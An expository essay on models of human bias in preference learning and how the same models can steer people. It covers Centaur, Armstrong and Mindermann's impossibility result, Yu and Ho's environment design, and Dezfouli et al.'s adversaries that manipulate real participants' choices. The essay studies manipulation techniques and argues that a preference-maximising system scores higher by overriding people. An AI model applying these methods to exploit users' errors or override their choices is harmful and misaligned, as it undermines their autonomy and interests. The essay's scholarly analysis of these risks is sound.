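# Accurate models of human bias and the power to manipulate

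## Why does a system that learns human preferences need to know how people err?

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs some account of what that person wants. Few people could write out their preferences in full, so researchers have built systems that infer them from evidence, such as the person's choices or corrections. This is called reward inference, where "reward" means a number that measures how much a person values an outcome. But people make mistakes, and many of those mistakes are systematic. For instance, people tend to overvalue what they can have right now. A system that assumes every choice reflects what the person wants will treat these errors as preferences.

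The obvious remedy is a bias model, which predicts how people's choices systematically depart from what would serve their own preferences. Such a model is dual-use, meaning it can help or harm people, because anyone who can predict when people choose against their own preferences also knows something about how to cause such choices. It is an open question how much power over people this gives in practice, and whether a designer can understand people's biases without gaining that power.

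### From choices to preferences

Most work on reward inference starts from Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often than worse ones, with random errors and no systematic ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe it as the most popular model of noisy choice in the field. For two options, A and B, it gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

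Here P(A) is the probability that the person picks A, and exp is the exponential function. d is how much more the person values A than B, so it is negative if they prefer B. β (beta) measures how reliably the person's choices follow their preferences. At β = 0, they are equally likely to pick A or B. As β grows, they come to pick A nearly every time, even if they value it only slightly more than B. In reward inference, the observer counts the person's choices, assumes a value for β and solves the formula for d.

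Suppose someone uses a vending machine every day and picks crisps over fruit 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so with β = 1 the formula gives d = ln 4 = 1.39, a preference for crisps. Now suppose that immediacy, the prospect of salt and fat within seconds, adds 2 to the appeal of crisps at the moment of choice, and that the person would reject this pull on reflection. The choices then reflect d + 2, so d + 2 = 1.39 and d = −0.61. On reflection the person prefers fruit, and without that pull they would choose it about 65% of the time. Including the bias in the model reverses the inferred preference, even though the purchases are the same.

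A bias model that has the right kind of error can also get the person's preference backwards if it is wrong about the size of the error or how noisy the person's choices are. Choices alone determine only the product of β and the total difference in appeal. With β = 0.5, the total would be 2.77, and subtracting 2 for immediacy would still leave a preference for crisps of 0.77.

### Where bias models come from

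The most direct method is to take a bias from psychology and write it into the model by hand. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this with hyperbolic discounting, where the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and slowly after that. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. The model also allowed for false beliefs, such as not knowing that a restaurant had closed.

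Evans and colleagues tested their model on a simulated diner walking through a small grid of streets. In three outings, the diner ate at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a long detour to the café that avoided passing a doughnut shop. A model without time inconsistency infers that the diner prefers doughnuts and can only treat the detour as noise. Their model, which can explain the detour as an effort to avoid temptation, gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54% agreed, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is consistent with an even split. This is weak evidence for the model, and human opinion was the only standard available to check it against.

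Evans and colleagues also mention a person who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A model could predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value. This applies even more to models that researchers fit to data, because those models are built to predict behavior.

A hand-written model of bias covers only what psychologists have already described, but neural networks can pick up patterns nobody has named. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, describe a network that Peterson and colleagues trained in 2021 on about 13,000 problems of risky choice. It captured patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also recovered on its own the S-shaped curve that prospect theory, a leading account of choice under risk, uses to describe how people value gains and losses. Other researchers use recurrent networks, which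 draw on a person's earlier choices and rewards to make the next prediction. In an early attempt at reward inference, Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the bias along with the reward. By Chan and colleagues' account, the gain over simply assuming Boltzmann rationality was very limited, which Shah's team attributed to the brittleness of their network.

The broadest human models now start from a language model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built one called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments transcribed into text, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained an added set equal to 0.15% of the original number. They scored the model only on the words that recorded a human response,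 so Centaur learned to predict what people did and not to complete the experimenters' instructions.

Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the choices people made. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without Centaur's extra training 0.58, and a set of specialised psychological models 0.56. This means Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% on geometric average, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also improved on Llama in an experiment with a new cover story, in one with an extra option, and in logical reasoning, a subject the team had deliberately kept out of the training data.

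Predicting choices one step at a time is an easier test than it looks, because someone who always guesses "the same as last time" will be right about most people most of the time. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) therefore had Centaur generate whole sequences of choices from its own earlier ones. In a task where the better of two options switches halfway through, Centaur had predicted people's choices better than Llama, but when it generated its own choices it adapted weakly to the switch, and in some runs not at all. The two teams disagree about a second task. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, running on its own, earned about as much as people did and explored in a similar way, while Namazova and colleagues found that it failed to reproduce the effect the task is designed to measure.

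Such models seem to do more than extrapolate from past choices. When Oh and Gobet blanked out what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, their models lost 75.7% of what they had gained from training. They also found that models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters could match their 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments, while larger models kept a clear lead on unfamiliar experiments. Each of their models took between 3 and 49 hours to train on a single processor. Training a decent predictor of human choice in well-studied situations therefore takes little compute, but a predictor that carries over to new situations is harder to obtain.

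*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces a larger successor dataset, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and annotations such as age and nationality. Researchers have also started to model individuals. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) followed 591 people across sets of tasks and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. The improvement over Centaur was small and depended on having the right person's earlier behaviour. When the model predicted learning tasks from a different category of task, its score was 0.787, compared with Centaur's 0.828 (lower is better).

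None of these systems is a bias model as it stands. Centaur might predict the smoker's next cigarette very well, but we still wouldn't know from the prediction whether the smoker wants it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a related criticism from psychology, that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. To identify errors from predicted choices, someone has to specify which part of the behaviour expresses a preference and which part is a mistake.

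### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of data can do this sorting by itself. They assume the observer already has the most that data could supply, which is perfect knowledge of the person's policy π, or what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to infer the reward function R, which records what the person values. But the observer can't see R or the planner p, which turns values into actions and includes skill, habit and bias. Together, the planner and reward function produce the policy, so p(R) = π.

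The first step of the argument pairs an arbitrary reward function with a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. The pair fits the behaviour perfectly, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. Similarly, in the vending machine example, the choices at β = 1 fix only the sum of preference and bias, at 1.39, so any preference fits if the observer is free to choose the bias. Drawing on a result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that whatever the system then does on the person's behalf, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

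Scientists meet this sort of problem constantly, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they deal with it by preferring simple explanations. The second and more surprising step is that simplicity does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they exhibit three degenerate pairs, explanations that fit perfectly and are absurd. Applied to a customer who always takes the crisps, they come out as follows:

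- The customer values nothing (the reward is zero everywhere), and the planner simply outputs their behaviour.
- The customer values doing exactly what they do, with a reward of 1 for each action they in fact take and 0 for any other, and pursues this with perfect rationality.
- The customer hates everything they do, and the planner unfailingly picks the worst option.

All three degenerate pairs are about as short as an explanation can be. In any pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces π, so no pair can be much simpler than π, and each degenerate pair is π with a line or two of code added. If we reverse the sign of a sensible explanation's reward and have its planner aim for the opposite of what it did before, the behaviour stays the same and the explanation gets barely any longer. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who likes crisps from someone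 who loathes them and always chooses badly. All this assumes a reasonable programming language, in which operations like reversing a sign are short to write.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the last step but do not prove it, and they call its conclusion a conjecture. They expect the explanation that people would recognise as correct to be considerably longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify the strength of every bias in every situation, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to define what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that across cultures, with one another and with their own earlier opinions. If the conjecture is right, a learner that favours simplicity will tend to pick an absurd explanation over the true one.

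The learner also needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as choosing well, that it cannot get from observing behaviour. People judge one another's preferences and lapses all the time, and often agree, so they must already share many such assumptions. In the vending-machine example, the assumption was that the 2 points of immediacy are an error and not part of what the customer values. Asking the customer is a reasonable way to support it, but does not remove the need for such assumptions, because people's reports of their own values shift with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

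Looking inside a person's decision process might help a system infer their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker either because she judges from the cards that she will win, or because she judges from Bob's manner that she will lose and wants to lose to flatter him. She takes the same action in both cases, but with opposite goals. An observer could tell the goals apart from her reasoning, but only by knowing what the parts of that reasoning referred to, which is a hard problem in its own right with a human brain.

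*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who is still learning what their options are worth and misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate. For example, a gambler who notices only half of their wins behaves the same way at machines that pay out half the time as an attentive gambler does at machines that pay out a quarter of the time. An observer who sees only their choices can do no better than guess which gambler they are watching. In some cases, the observer can learn how a person errs by interfering with what happens to them. If a gambler might have confirmation bias, and explain away losses on a machine they already trust, the observer can cancel that machine's payouts for a while. An unbiased gambler gives up on the machine, while a biased one plays on. The test can't distinguish a gambler who merely overlooks wins from an attentive one, because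 a run of losses looks the same to both.

With the right assumptions, the gains can be large. Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases, including short-sightedness and over-optimism. They used simulations partly because nobody can check an inference against a real person's true reward function. In small artificial worlds, a learner with the correct model of a bias could infer rewards better from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. This held for nearly every bias they tried, at some strength.

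Biased behaviour can reveal more about what a person wants than rational behaviour does, because it can vary more with those wants. In one driving simulation, a far-sighted driver merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed. A short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed swerved off the road to overtake, revealing that preference. Fully identifying which of four possible reward functions a driver had would have required 1.39 units of information. The short-sighted driver's behaviour provided about 0.70 and the far-sighted driver's 0.004. Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational customer with even a slight preference for crisps would buy them every time, so their choices would never reveal how slight the preference was.

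Modeling a biased person as merely noisy, or "Boltzmann rational", sometimes gave worse results than making no inference and keeping the initial guess. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was still much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. The people were simulated and had one well-defined bias each, while real people have several at once, some of them probably undiscovered. Still, the result gives anyone building a system that learns preferences a strong reason to want an accurate model of human error.

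### Influence through errors and influence through reasons

Whether that accuracy is also dangerous depends partly on what counts as manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort existing definitions by four features. Incentive is whether training rewards the system for changing people, and intent is whether the system behaves as though it were planning the change. Covertness is how unaware the person is of the attempt, and harm is whether they end up worse off. They do not settle on one definition, because each feature causes problems. There is no agreed way to measure intent in a neural network. Judging harm means deciding which changes in people are bad, even in cases like organ donation, where enrolling people by default relies on their inertia but serves an end that many would applaud.

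A working definition of manipulation is influence that works through a person's errors or weak points rather than their reasons, usually covertly. This is close to a definition by Susser and colleagues, quoted by Carroll's team, that includes "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". But it leaves out their requirement of intent, because a system can learn to exploit an error simply because doing so was rewarded in training. It also doesn't require harm, which has to be judged separately in each case.

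Researchers disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll and colleagues think it probably does, because someone who knows about the influence is either persuaded, if they assent to it, or coerced, if they don't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) gives the guilt trip as a counterexample, since the target may recognize it and still give in. Covertness is better treated as a common sign of manipulation than as a condition for it.

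Persuasion by reasons, in contrast, offers a consideration that the person can examine and reject. Manipulation can also use only true statements. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can describe real recent crashes and rely on the friend to misjudge the odds. Coercion removes the acceptable alternatives but leaves the person's judgement intact. Some cases are unclear under any of these definitions. The graphic pictures in anti-smoking campaigns, for example, add no information, yet few people would confidently call them manipulative.

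Armstrong and Mindermann formally define a system as overriding someone's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their own way of choosing serves those preferences badly. They acknowledge that this is too broad, because it also covers a system that leaves people as fallible as they were. But it includes the case that matters most for reward inference. A vending machine that displays the salt content of each packet gives the customer something to weigh, whereas one that lights up the crisps whenever it predicts from its records that the customer is least able to wait exploits their bias toward immediate rewards. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will count the resulting sale as further evidence that the customer prefers crisps.

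## How can one model serve both to understand people and to steer them?

A bias model can be written as P(action | situation, preference), the probability that a person takes an action given their situation and what they value. The same model can be used to understand people or to steer them, depending on which of the three quantities is unknown. An observer who knows the situation and the action can use it to infer what the person values, while a planner who wants a particular action can use it to find a situation that makes that action likely.

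Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, draw a similar distinction for engineers. A forward model predicts what people will do from their beliefs and goals, while an inverse model infers their beliefs and goals from what they did. An inverse model can include a forward model. A team that builds a system to infer preferences in this way therefore also builds a predictor of behaviour, which a planner can use to steer people.

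### One equation with several users

For the customer at the vending machine, with β = 1, the bias model is

P(crisps) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + b)))

where d is the customer's preference for crisps on reflection, −0.61, and b is the pull of the situation. If the customer chooses on the spot, immediacy makes b equal to 2 and crisps sell 80% of the time. If they order a day ahead, b is 0 and crisps sell 35% of the time.

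A seller who earns more on crisps will keep customers choosing on the spot. For customers to pick crisps 90% of the time, the odds would have to be 9 to 1, so d + b would have to be ln 9 = 2.20 and b would have to be 2.81. The seller would need to find something that adds another 0.81 to b. A protective designer who wants the customer to pick fruit at least half the time needs b to be no more than 0.61, and ordering ahead achieves that. A preference learner leaves the machine unchanged and solves for d.

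A model that assumes no bias has no b, so it predicts an 80% chance of crisps no matter when the customer chooses. A seller who trusted it and moved 1,000 sales to advance orders would expect to sell 800 packets of crisps but would sell about 350. The designer, using this model, would see no reason to offer advance orders.

People searching the web tend to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones are further down. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes how researchers measured this habit by tracking people's eyes. Their work led to ranking algorithms that allow for the possibility that a top result gets clicks because of its position. An advertiser could use the same measurement to work out how much the top position is worth for a poor product.

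In *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers*, Yu and Ho (2022) developed a general method for finding situations that steer people's choices. A "principal", such as a website or an AI assistant, has a limited budget for changing the surroundings in which someone makes a series of choices. That person either is short-sighted, ignoring everything beyond a few steps, or discounts the future hyperbolically. The algorithms look for the changes that lead the person to make the best choices for the principal. Yu and Ho proved that a principal who wrongly treats a short-sighted person as rational can get almost none of the payoff that the correct model would have brought.

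Yu and Ho also simulated people whose goals matched the principal's, were unrelated to them, or were their exact opposite. The method could steer all of these people, although it generally needed a bigger budget when the goals differed. Yu and Ho used the same algorithms for the cooperative and adversarial cases and changed only the simulated person's goals.

Research on present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits, has a similar range of users. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) describes Alice, who counts later costs and rewards at a third of their size. A final reward of 24 seems worth only 8 to her at the start, so she rejects a route that seems to cost 8⅓. Left to herself, she takes another route that skips a task that matters to Bob. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) studies how a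 principal, such as a teacher or a platform, can change a network of tasks so that the person completes the ones the principal has picked.

The planner can also be the person who has the bias. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) considers people who foresee their own lapses, such as an overspender who puts most of their money into a savings scheme that makes withdrawals costly. In one of its examples, a tiny increase in the reward for the last step makes the person behave optimally from the start. Someone with an accurate model of the bias can find small changes that have such large effects, whichever way they want to steer the person.

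### Why steering takes less knowledge than understanding

One of Yu and Ho's tools is a small incentive at the moment of choice, and their method calculates exactly how large it must be. The incentive has to make up the difference between how good the person's favourite option seems to them and how good the principal's preferred option seems. For instance, if a customer orders a day ahead, crisps trail the customer's favourite option by 0.61, so the seller has to offer a discount worth that much to get an even chance of a sale. If the customer chooses on the spot, immediacy adds 2 to the appeal of crisps without any discount. A bias towards the principal's preferred option therefore reduces the incentive the principal has to offer.

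The price depends only on how good the options seem to the person, so it does not matter to the seller how much of that appeal is preference and how much is error. Suppose two analysts look at the vending machine's records. One concludes that the customer prefers fruit by 0.61 and that immediacy pulls them towards crisps by 2. The other concludes that the customer prefers crisps by 1.39 and that, when they order ahead, a wish to seem virtuous pulls them towards fruit by 2. Both accounts predict an 80% chance of choosing crisps on the spot and a 35% chance a day ahead.

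The seller can use either account, since both imply selling on the spot. The protective designer needs to know which one is correct, because advance orders help the customer if the first analyst is right and hinder them if the second is. The preference learner can't get an answer from them, because the analysts disagree about the preferences it is trying to learn.

The same asymmetry follows from Armstrong and Mindermann's result that perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour does not determine their values, though they do not draw this conclusion themselves. They point out that such knowledge includes what the person would do while being manipulated or coerced. A manipulator with this knowledge only has to search it for a situation that produces the desired action, but a value learner with the same knowledge still needs assumptions about which behaviour is a mistake.

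The manipulator therefore needs to know less than the value learner, while someone who wants to protect people from their errors needs to know as much. Most manipulators want something they can observe, like a sale or a vote, but one who specifically wanted to leave people worse off by their own standards would have to know those standards.

Kleinberg et al. come closest to stating this asymmetry. They imagine a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner can't resist Doritos and has coped by buying only small bags. The pantry gradually replaces them with more and larger bags, and the owner eats far more than they want to. Kleinberg et al. point out that the pantry would be a success if the goal were to increase eating, because it has learned what the owner will eat, but it fails at its purpose of learning what the owner prefers.

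Kleinberg et al. report an audit of Facebook, whose feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. The feed ranked posts from friends of another race or religion lower, even after the auditors accounted for users' interest in the content. When asked directly, users said they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally. The auditors needed a survey to discover this because records of engagement could not show which clicks users would endorse on reflection.

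A model can even predict people's behavior accurately while misunderstanding its causes. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that simulate how a particular person thinks. Such a system might correctly predict that a patient will miss appointments, but attribute this to low motivation when the real cause is unreliable transport. The mistake doesn't matter to an insurer who only wants to know which patients will miss appointments, but a clinic that wants to help might send encouragement to a patient who needs transport.

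The dual use of these models matters more as prediction improves. Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that machine learning can now outperform classic economic models at predicting how people bargain, how they choose under uncertainty and what jobs and wages they will have. Anyone who wants to steer people can use those predictions as they are.

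### Planning a deception with prospect theory

Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, used a bias model to plan a deception outright. Their setting is defensive. A defender with limited resources faces a human adversary and arranges the environment so that the adversary expects good returns and gets poor ones. The adversary's view of each action comes from prospect theory:

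V = Σ v(x) · w(p(x))

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x of the action, and p(x) is the probability of each. The value function v gives how much an outcome seems to be worth. Wu and colleagues set it to x^0.88, so that each additional unit of reward counts for slightly less. (Full prospect theory also treats losses differently from gains, but their adversary only gains.) The weighting function w gives how large a probability seems:

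w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1, people take probabilities at face value. At γ = 0.6, the value in Wu and colleagues' worked example, people treat a 1% chance as about 5.8% and a 90% chance as about 70%.

A 1% chance of $100 and a certain $1 are both worth $1 on average. But with these functions, the $100 feels like 57.5 and its probability like 0.058, so the gamble has a perceived value of about 3.3, compared with 1 for the certain dollar. A defender who has to leave the adversary something to gain would therefore benefit from making it a long shot.

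In Wu and colleagues' example, the adversary chooses between two actions with true average rewards of 2.3 and 2.5. The two functions turn these into perceived rewards of 2.07 and 1.86, so the worse action looks better. Wu and colleagues assume that people choose each action with a probability proportional to its perceived reward, so the effect on behaviour is small. The adversary picks the worse action 53% of the time, compared with 48% if they saw the rewards correctly.

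Wu and colleagues then planned police patrols for 35 street intersections in San Francisco, using four weeks of crime records from 2018. An intersection's reward to a criminal was the number of crimes recorded nearby divided by the patrol hours assigned to it. The program had to distribute 400 patrol hours to minimise the criminal's total true reward over 20 steps, while keeping the chance of a visit to any of three sensitive intersections below 30%. In under four minutes, it found a plan with a 19% chance of such a visit.

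This shows that a planner can use a published theory of human error in an optimiser to produce a plan, but not that the theory improved the plan. Wu and colleagues did not test the plan on real people or compare it with one designed for an unbiased criminal. The program mostly sent patrols to the sensitive intersections and those with the most crime, and a planner unaware of prospect theory might have done the same. Every move in the simulation also had roughly the same high chance of success, so misjudging the odds could do little to make one move look better than another.

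### Objections to the argument

One objection is that knowing how to steer people is different from wanting to. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that the same prediction could help a therapist avoid shaming a patient or help a platform choose its most exploitative message, depending on the motives of whoever uses it. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) accepts that a model that learns a person's values and weaknesses gains power to manipulate that person. She argues that developers can manage the risk through transparency, user control and fixed limits on what the system may adapt.

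An accurate model of human bias does not lead to manipulation without a motive, but many people and companies already have one, and a system can acquire one from a goal that sounds harmless. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a system that tries to satisfy a person's preferences but is slightly unsure what they are. It can leave the person alone, or override them so that they pursue something else. It assigns a small probability, ε, to the possibility that whatever the person pursues after the override is what they truly want in that situation.

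Suppose that, on a scale up to 1, the person can get at most 0.40 of what they now want. The system could instead make them pursue something fully achievable, which is worth 1 if they truly want it but 0.395 by their present wants. If ε is 1%, overriding them scores 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.395 = 0.401, which is higher than the score for leaving them alone.

When a person makes mistakes, leaving them alone leads to a worse outcome by their own values than the best one possible, so a system that can take over their choices scores higher by doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics can't yet represent the value of self-determination. The result applies to a system that maximises its estimate of a person's preferences and has the means to override them, and most present systems don't clearly fit that description. Still, it means designers can't rely on a benevolent goal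 alone to keep a bias model from becoming a tool for control.

A second objection is that manipulators don't need a bias model. A seller can try different displays and keep whichever sells most, and the smart pantry found its owner's weakness without any concept of self-control. This objection is largely correct, and it fits the asymmetry, because a manipulator only needs to know what people do in each situation, which trial and error can reveal.

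A good model reduces the testing a seller has to do on real customers. By the usual statistical standards, a seller needs only about 15 customers per display to detect a difference between 80% and 35%, but about 6,000 to detect one between 80% and 82%. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible displays, which a good model can rank before any customer sees one. The model is even more useful when a failed attempt is expensive or would put the target on guard, as with a single large fraud. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a benign use, in which a clinic tries out treatments on a simulated patient because mistakes with the real one could be dangerous.

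The objection also implies that withholding bias models to prevent manipulation could hinder value learners more than manipulators. Manipulators could often use trial and error instead, but value learners can't determine from any number of trials which choices were errors unless they also have some standard for what counts as an error.

The third objection is that a model may fail just where a manipulator wants to use it. The vending machine's records cover pulls of 0 and 2, but the seller aiming for 90% needs 2.81. Flashing lights might add the missing 0.81, or they might annoy the customer. Kleinberg et al. make the general point that predictions outside the range of the data rest on assumptions. Ho and Griffiths add that psychology's many biases are tied to particular scenarios, and that it is hard to know which will dominate in a new one. An optimiser makes this worse because it searches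 for the situations where the model predicts the most extreme results, and some of those predictions will be extreme only because the model is wrong.

This is a good reason to doubt that a model of everyday choices would give anyone precise control over people in strange circumstances. It is a weaker reason for doubt in familiar circumstances, since the seller who keeps selling on the spot stays within the range of the data. A rough model can also be good enough. When Yu and Ho tried their method on 300 paid workers playing navigation games, it raised the workers' scores even though the model matched only 54% to 69% of their moves. The test favoured the method, since the workers shared the principal's goal and the game made them short-sighted by hiding distant rewards.

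A manipulator can also correct a faulty model from its results. If the lights put customers off, the seller will see sales fall and switch the lights off. A preference learner that corrects by the wrong amount for a customer's bias toward immediate rewards gets no such signal, because sales records don't show what the customer really wanted.

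## Does a better model of choice give more control over choice?

If people can use a model of choice to steer others, a more accurate model should let them steer better. Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated people, who behave exactly as some model predicts. To test the claim on real people, researchers have to fit a model to people's choices, use it to plan how to steer them, and try the plan on people who were not in the original data. The test is more informative if they also try a plan based on a worse model or on intuition alone. Several teams have run such experiments, mostly with online workers playing for small sums.

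### Training an adversary on a simulated person

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) presents a general method with two stages. The first stage trains a learner model, a recurrent neural network that predicts a person's next choice, on data from people doing the task with nobody trying to steer them. This small network uses at most ten units to carry information from one trial to the next, and the state of those units serves as a running summary of what the person has experienced.

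Dezfouli and colleagues then freeze the learner model and train an adversary against it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn it more reward. The adversary's actions are the rewards or images that the simulated person receives on each trial. It earns its own reward whenever the simulated person does what the experimenters want. It also has a budget, so it can't simply reward the simulated person for every target choice. The researchers considered it unfeasible to train the adversary on live people, because people respond slowly and the training needs so many trials. For their first task, they trained candidate adversaries for up to 900,000 steps.

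When a real person does the task, the learner model only tracks the person's history instead of making choices. It passes its summary of that history to the adversary, which sets the next reward.

The first task was a "bandit" task, named after slot machines. On each of 100 trials, people chose between a left and a right square, then saw a smiley face if the choice earned a reward or a sad face if it didn't. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square while trying to make people choose one of them, the target, as often as possible. The learner model came from data on 484 people. Dezfouli and colleagues then recruited 157 others on Amazon Mechanical Turk. These participants chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares carried the same number of rewards.

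The adversary did this mainly through timing. It tended to place the target's rewards on trials where the person was likely to choose the target, and the other square's rewards on trials where the person was unlikely to choose that square. It also adapted to individual habits. One simulated person tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting no reward, and the adversary used up the other square's rewards on those return trials.

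It is not obvious that this exploits a human error. Someone who finds more rewards on the left, and therefore goes left, is drawing a sensible conclusion from the evidence they have. Their mistake, if it is one, is to assume that the machine isn't reacting to their choices. Dezfouli and colleagues also ran their method on Q-learners, which are simple algorithms that keep an estimate, Q, of what each option pays. After choosing an option, a Q-learner updates its estimate by the rule

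Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is 1 if the choice earned a reward and 0 if it did not, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning. The Q-learner picks the option with the higher estimate more often. If α is 0.2 and an option's estimate starts at 0.5, two unrewarded tries lower it to 0.32. The estimate then stays there until the Q-learner tries that option again, however many rewards the option has carried in the meantime. An adversary trained for Q-learners got them to choose the target 73.4% of the time. So an adversary who controls the evidence can steer even a simple learning rule that has none of the biases psychologists have catalogued in people.

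The second task tested people's ability to withhold a response. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the "go" shape, which appeared 90% of the time, and do nothing for the "no-go" shape. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it had no information about how the person was responding. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the learner model on 770 people and tested the adversary on 139 others. These people made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had spread the no-go shapes across the session but put more of them near the end, when people in the training data made more errors. Two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, though the adversary controlled only the order. Both averages leave out anyone who made 32 errors or more, so we can learn little from the experiment about the least attentive people.

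The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units of money and can hand over any part of it. The experimenter triples that amount and gives it to a trustee, who decides how much to send back. People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to 232 people whose trustee had repaid at random. They then trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible.

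The profit-seeking adversary repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply as the game went on, and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee who repaid at random. The fairness-seeking adversary, which played 155 people, left a smaller gap between the players than either the profit-seeking adversary or the random trustee did. If an investor handed over 10 units, it sent back about a third of the resulting 30, which left both players with 20. If an investor handed over 4, no repayment could make their totals equal, because the investor had kept 16 and the trustee had at most 12. The fairness-seeking adversary therefore repaid generously early in the game to encourage larger investments, much as the profit-seeking one did.

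Dezfouli and colleagues switched the adversary from exploiting people to treating them fairly by changing only its goal. But the trust game doesn't show how much the learner model contributed. A human swindler without a model would also be generous early on and keep everything at the end, but the experiment compared the adversaries with random repayment, not with a strategy like that.

### What happens when the model is wrong

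The bandit task is a better comparison, because Dezfouli and colleagues built separate adversaries for people and for Q-learners and then swapped them. The results below are the percentage of trials in which each kind of learner chose the target. The "model of people" is the learner model fitted to human choices.

| Adversary built for | Q-learners | Model of people | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
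| Q-learners | 73.4% | 58.1% | not tested |
| People | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

The adversary built for Q-learners lost about 65% of its effect, measured from an even split, when it faced the model of people, and the one built for people lost about 80% when it faced Q-learners. The 58.1% is a simulated result, so the adversary built for Q-learners might have done somewhat better or worse with real people. The difference is still large, which suggests that much of the control came from having the right model.

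*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) had reported a similar result in simulations of the same task. A simple schedule, based on the idea that first impressions matter, put all the target's rewards at the beginning and all the other option's rewards at the end. With this schedule, Q-learners chose the target 55% of the time. A schedule optimised for Q-learners raised this to 64%, and a program that also adjusted the rewards to each learner's choices raised it to 70%. But with versions optimised for a different model of choice, called CATIE, Q-learners chose the target only 53% of the time under the fixed schedule and 52% under the adaptive program. Both did worse than the simple schedule, which used no model of choice.

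People differ from Q-learners in ways that make such failures likely. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) question an assumption common to many models of this type, that a few gradually updated quantities both summarize a person's past rewards and drive their next choice. If people remember more about the past than a running average, an adversary that manipulates a running average will miss much of what guides them.

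Even the adversary built for people did less well with real people (70%) than with the model of them (76.4%). Dezfouli and colleagues suggest two explanations. The people who supplied the training data came from an earlier study and may have differed from those in the test. The adversary may also have produced sequences of rewards that never occurred in ordinary play, so the learner model had no data on them and predicted badly, a problem known as covariate shift. Like any optimiser with an imperfect model, the adversary may have learned strategies that work only in simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues used small networks to limit this problem.

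Q-learners showed almost no such loss. They chose the target 73.4% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the model of them. This doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the Q-learners in training and testing were of the same kind, and they also follow a rule simple enough for a network to predict well in unfamiliar conditions.

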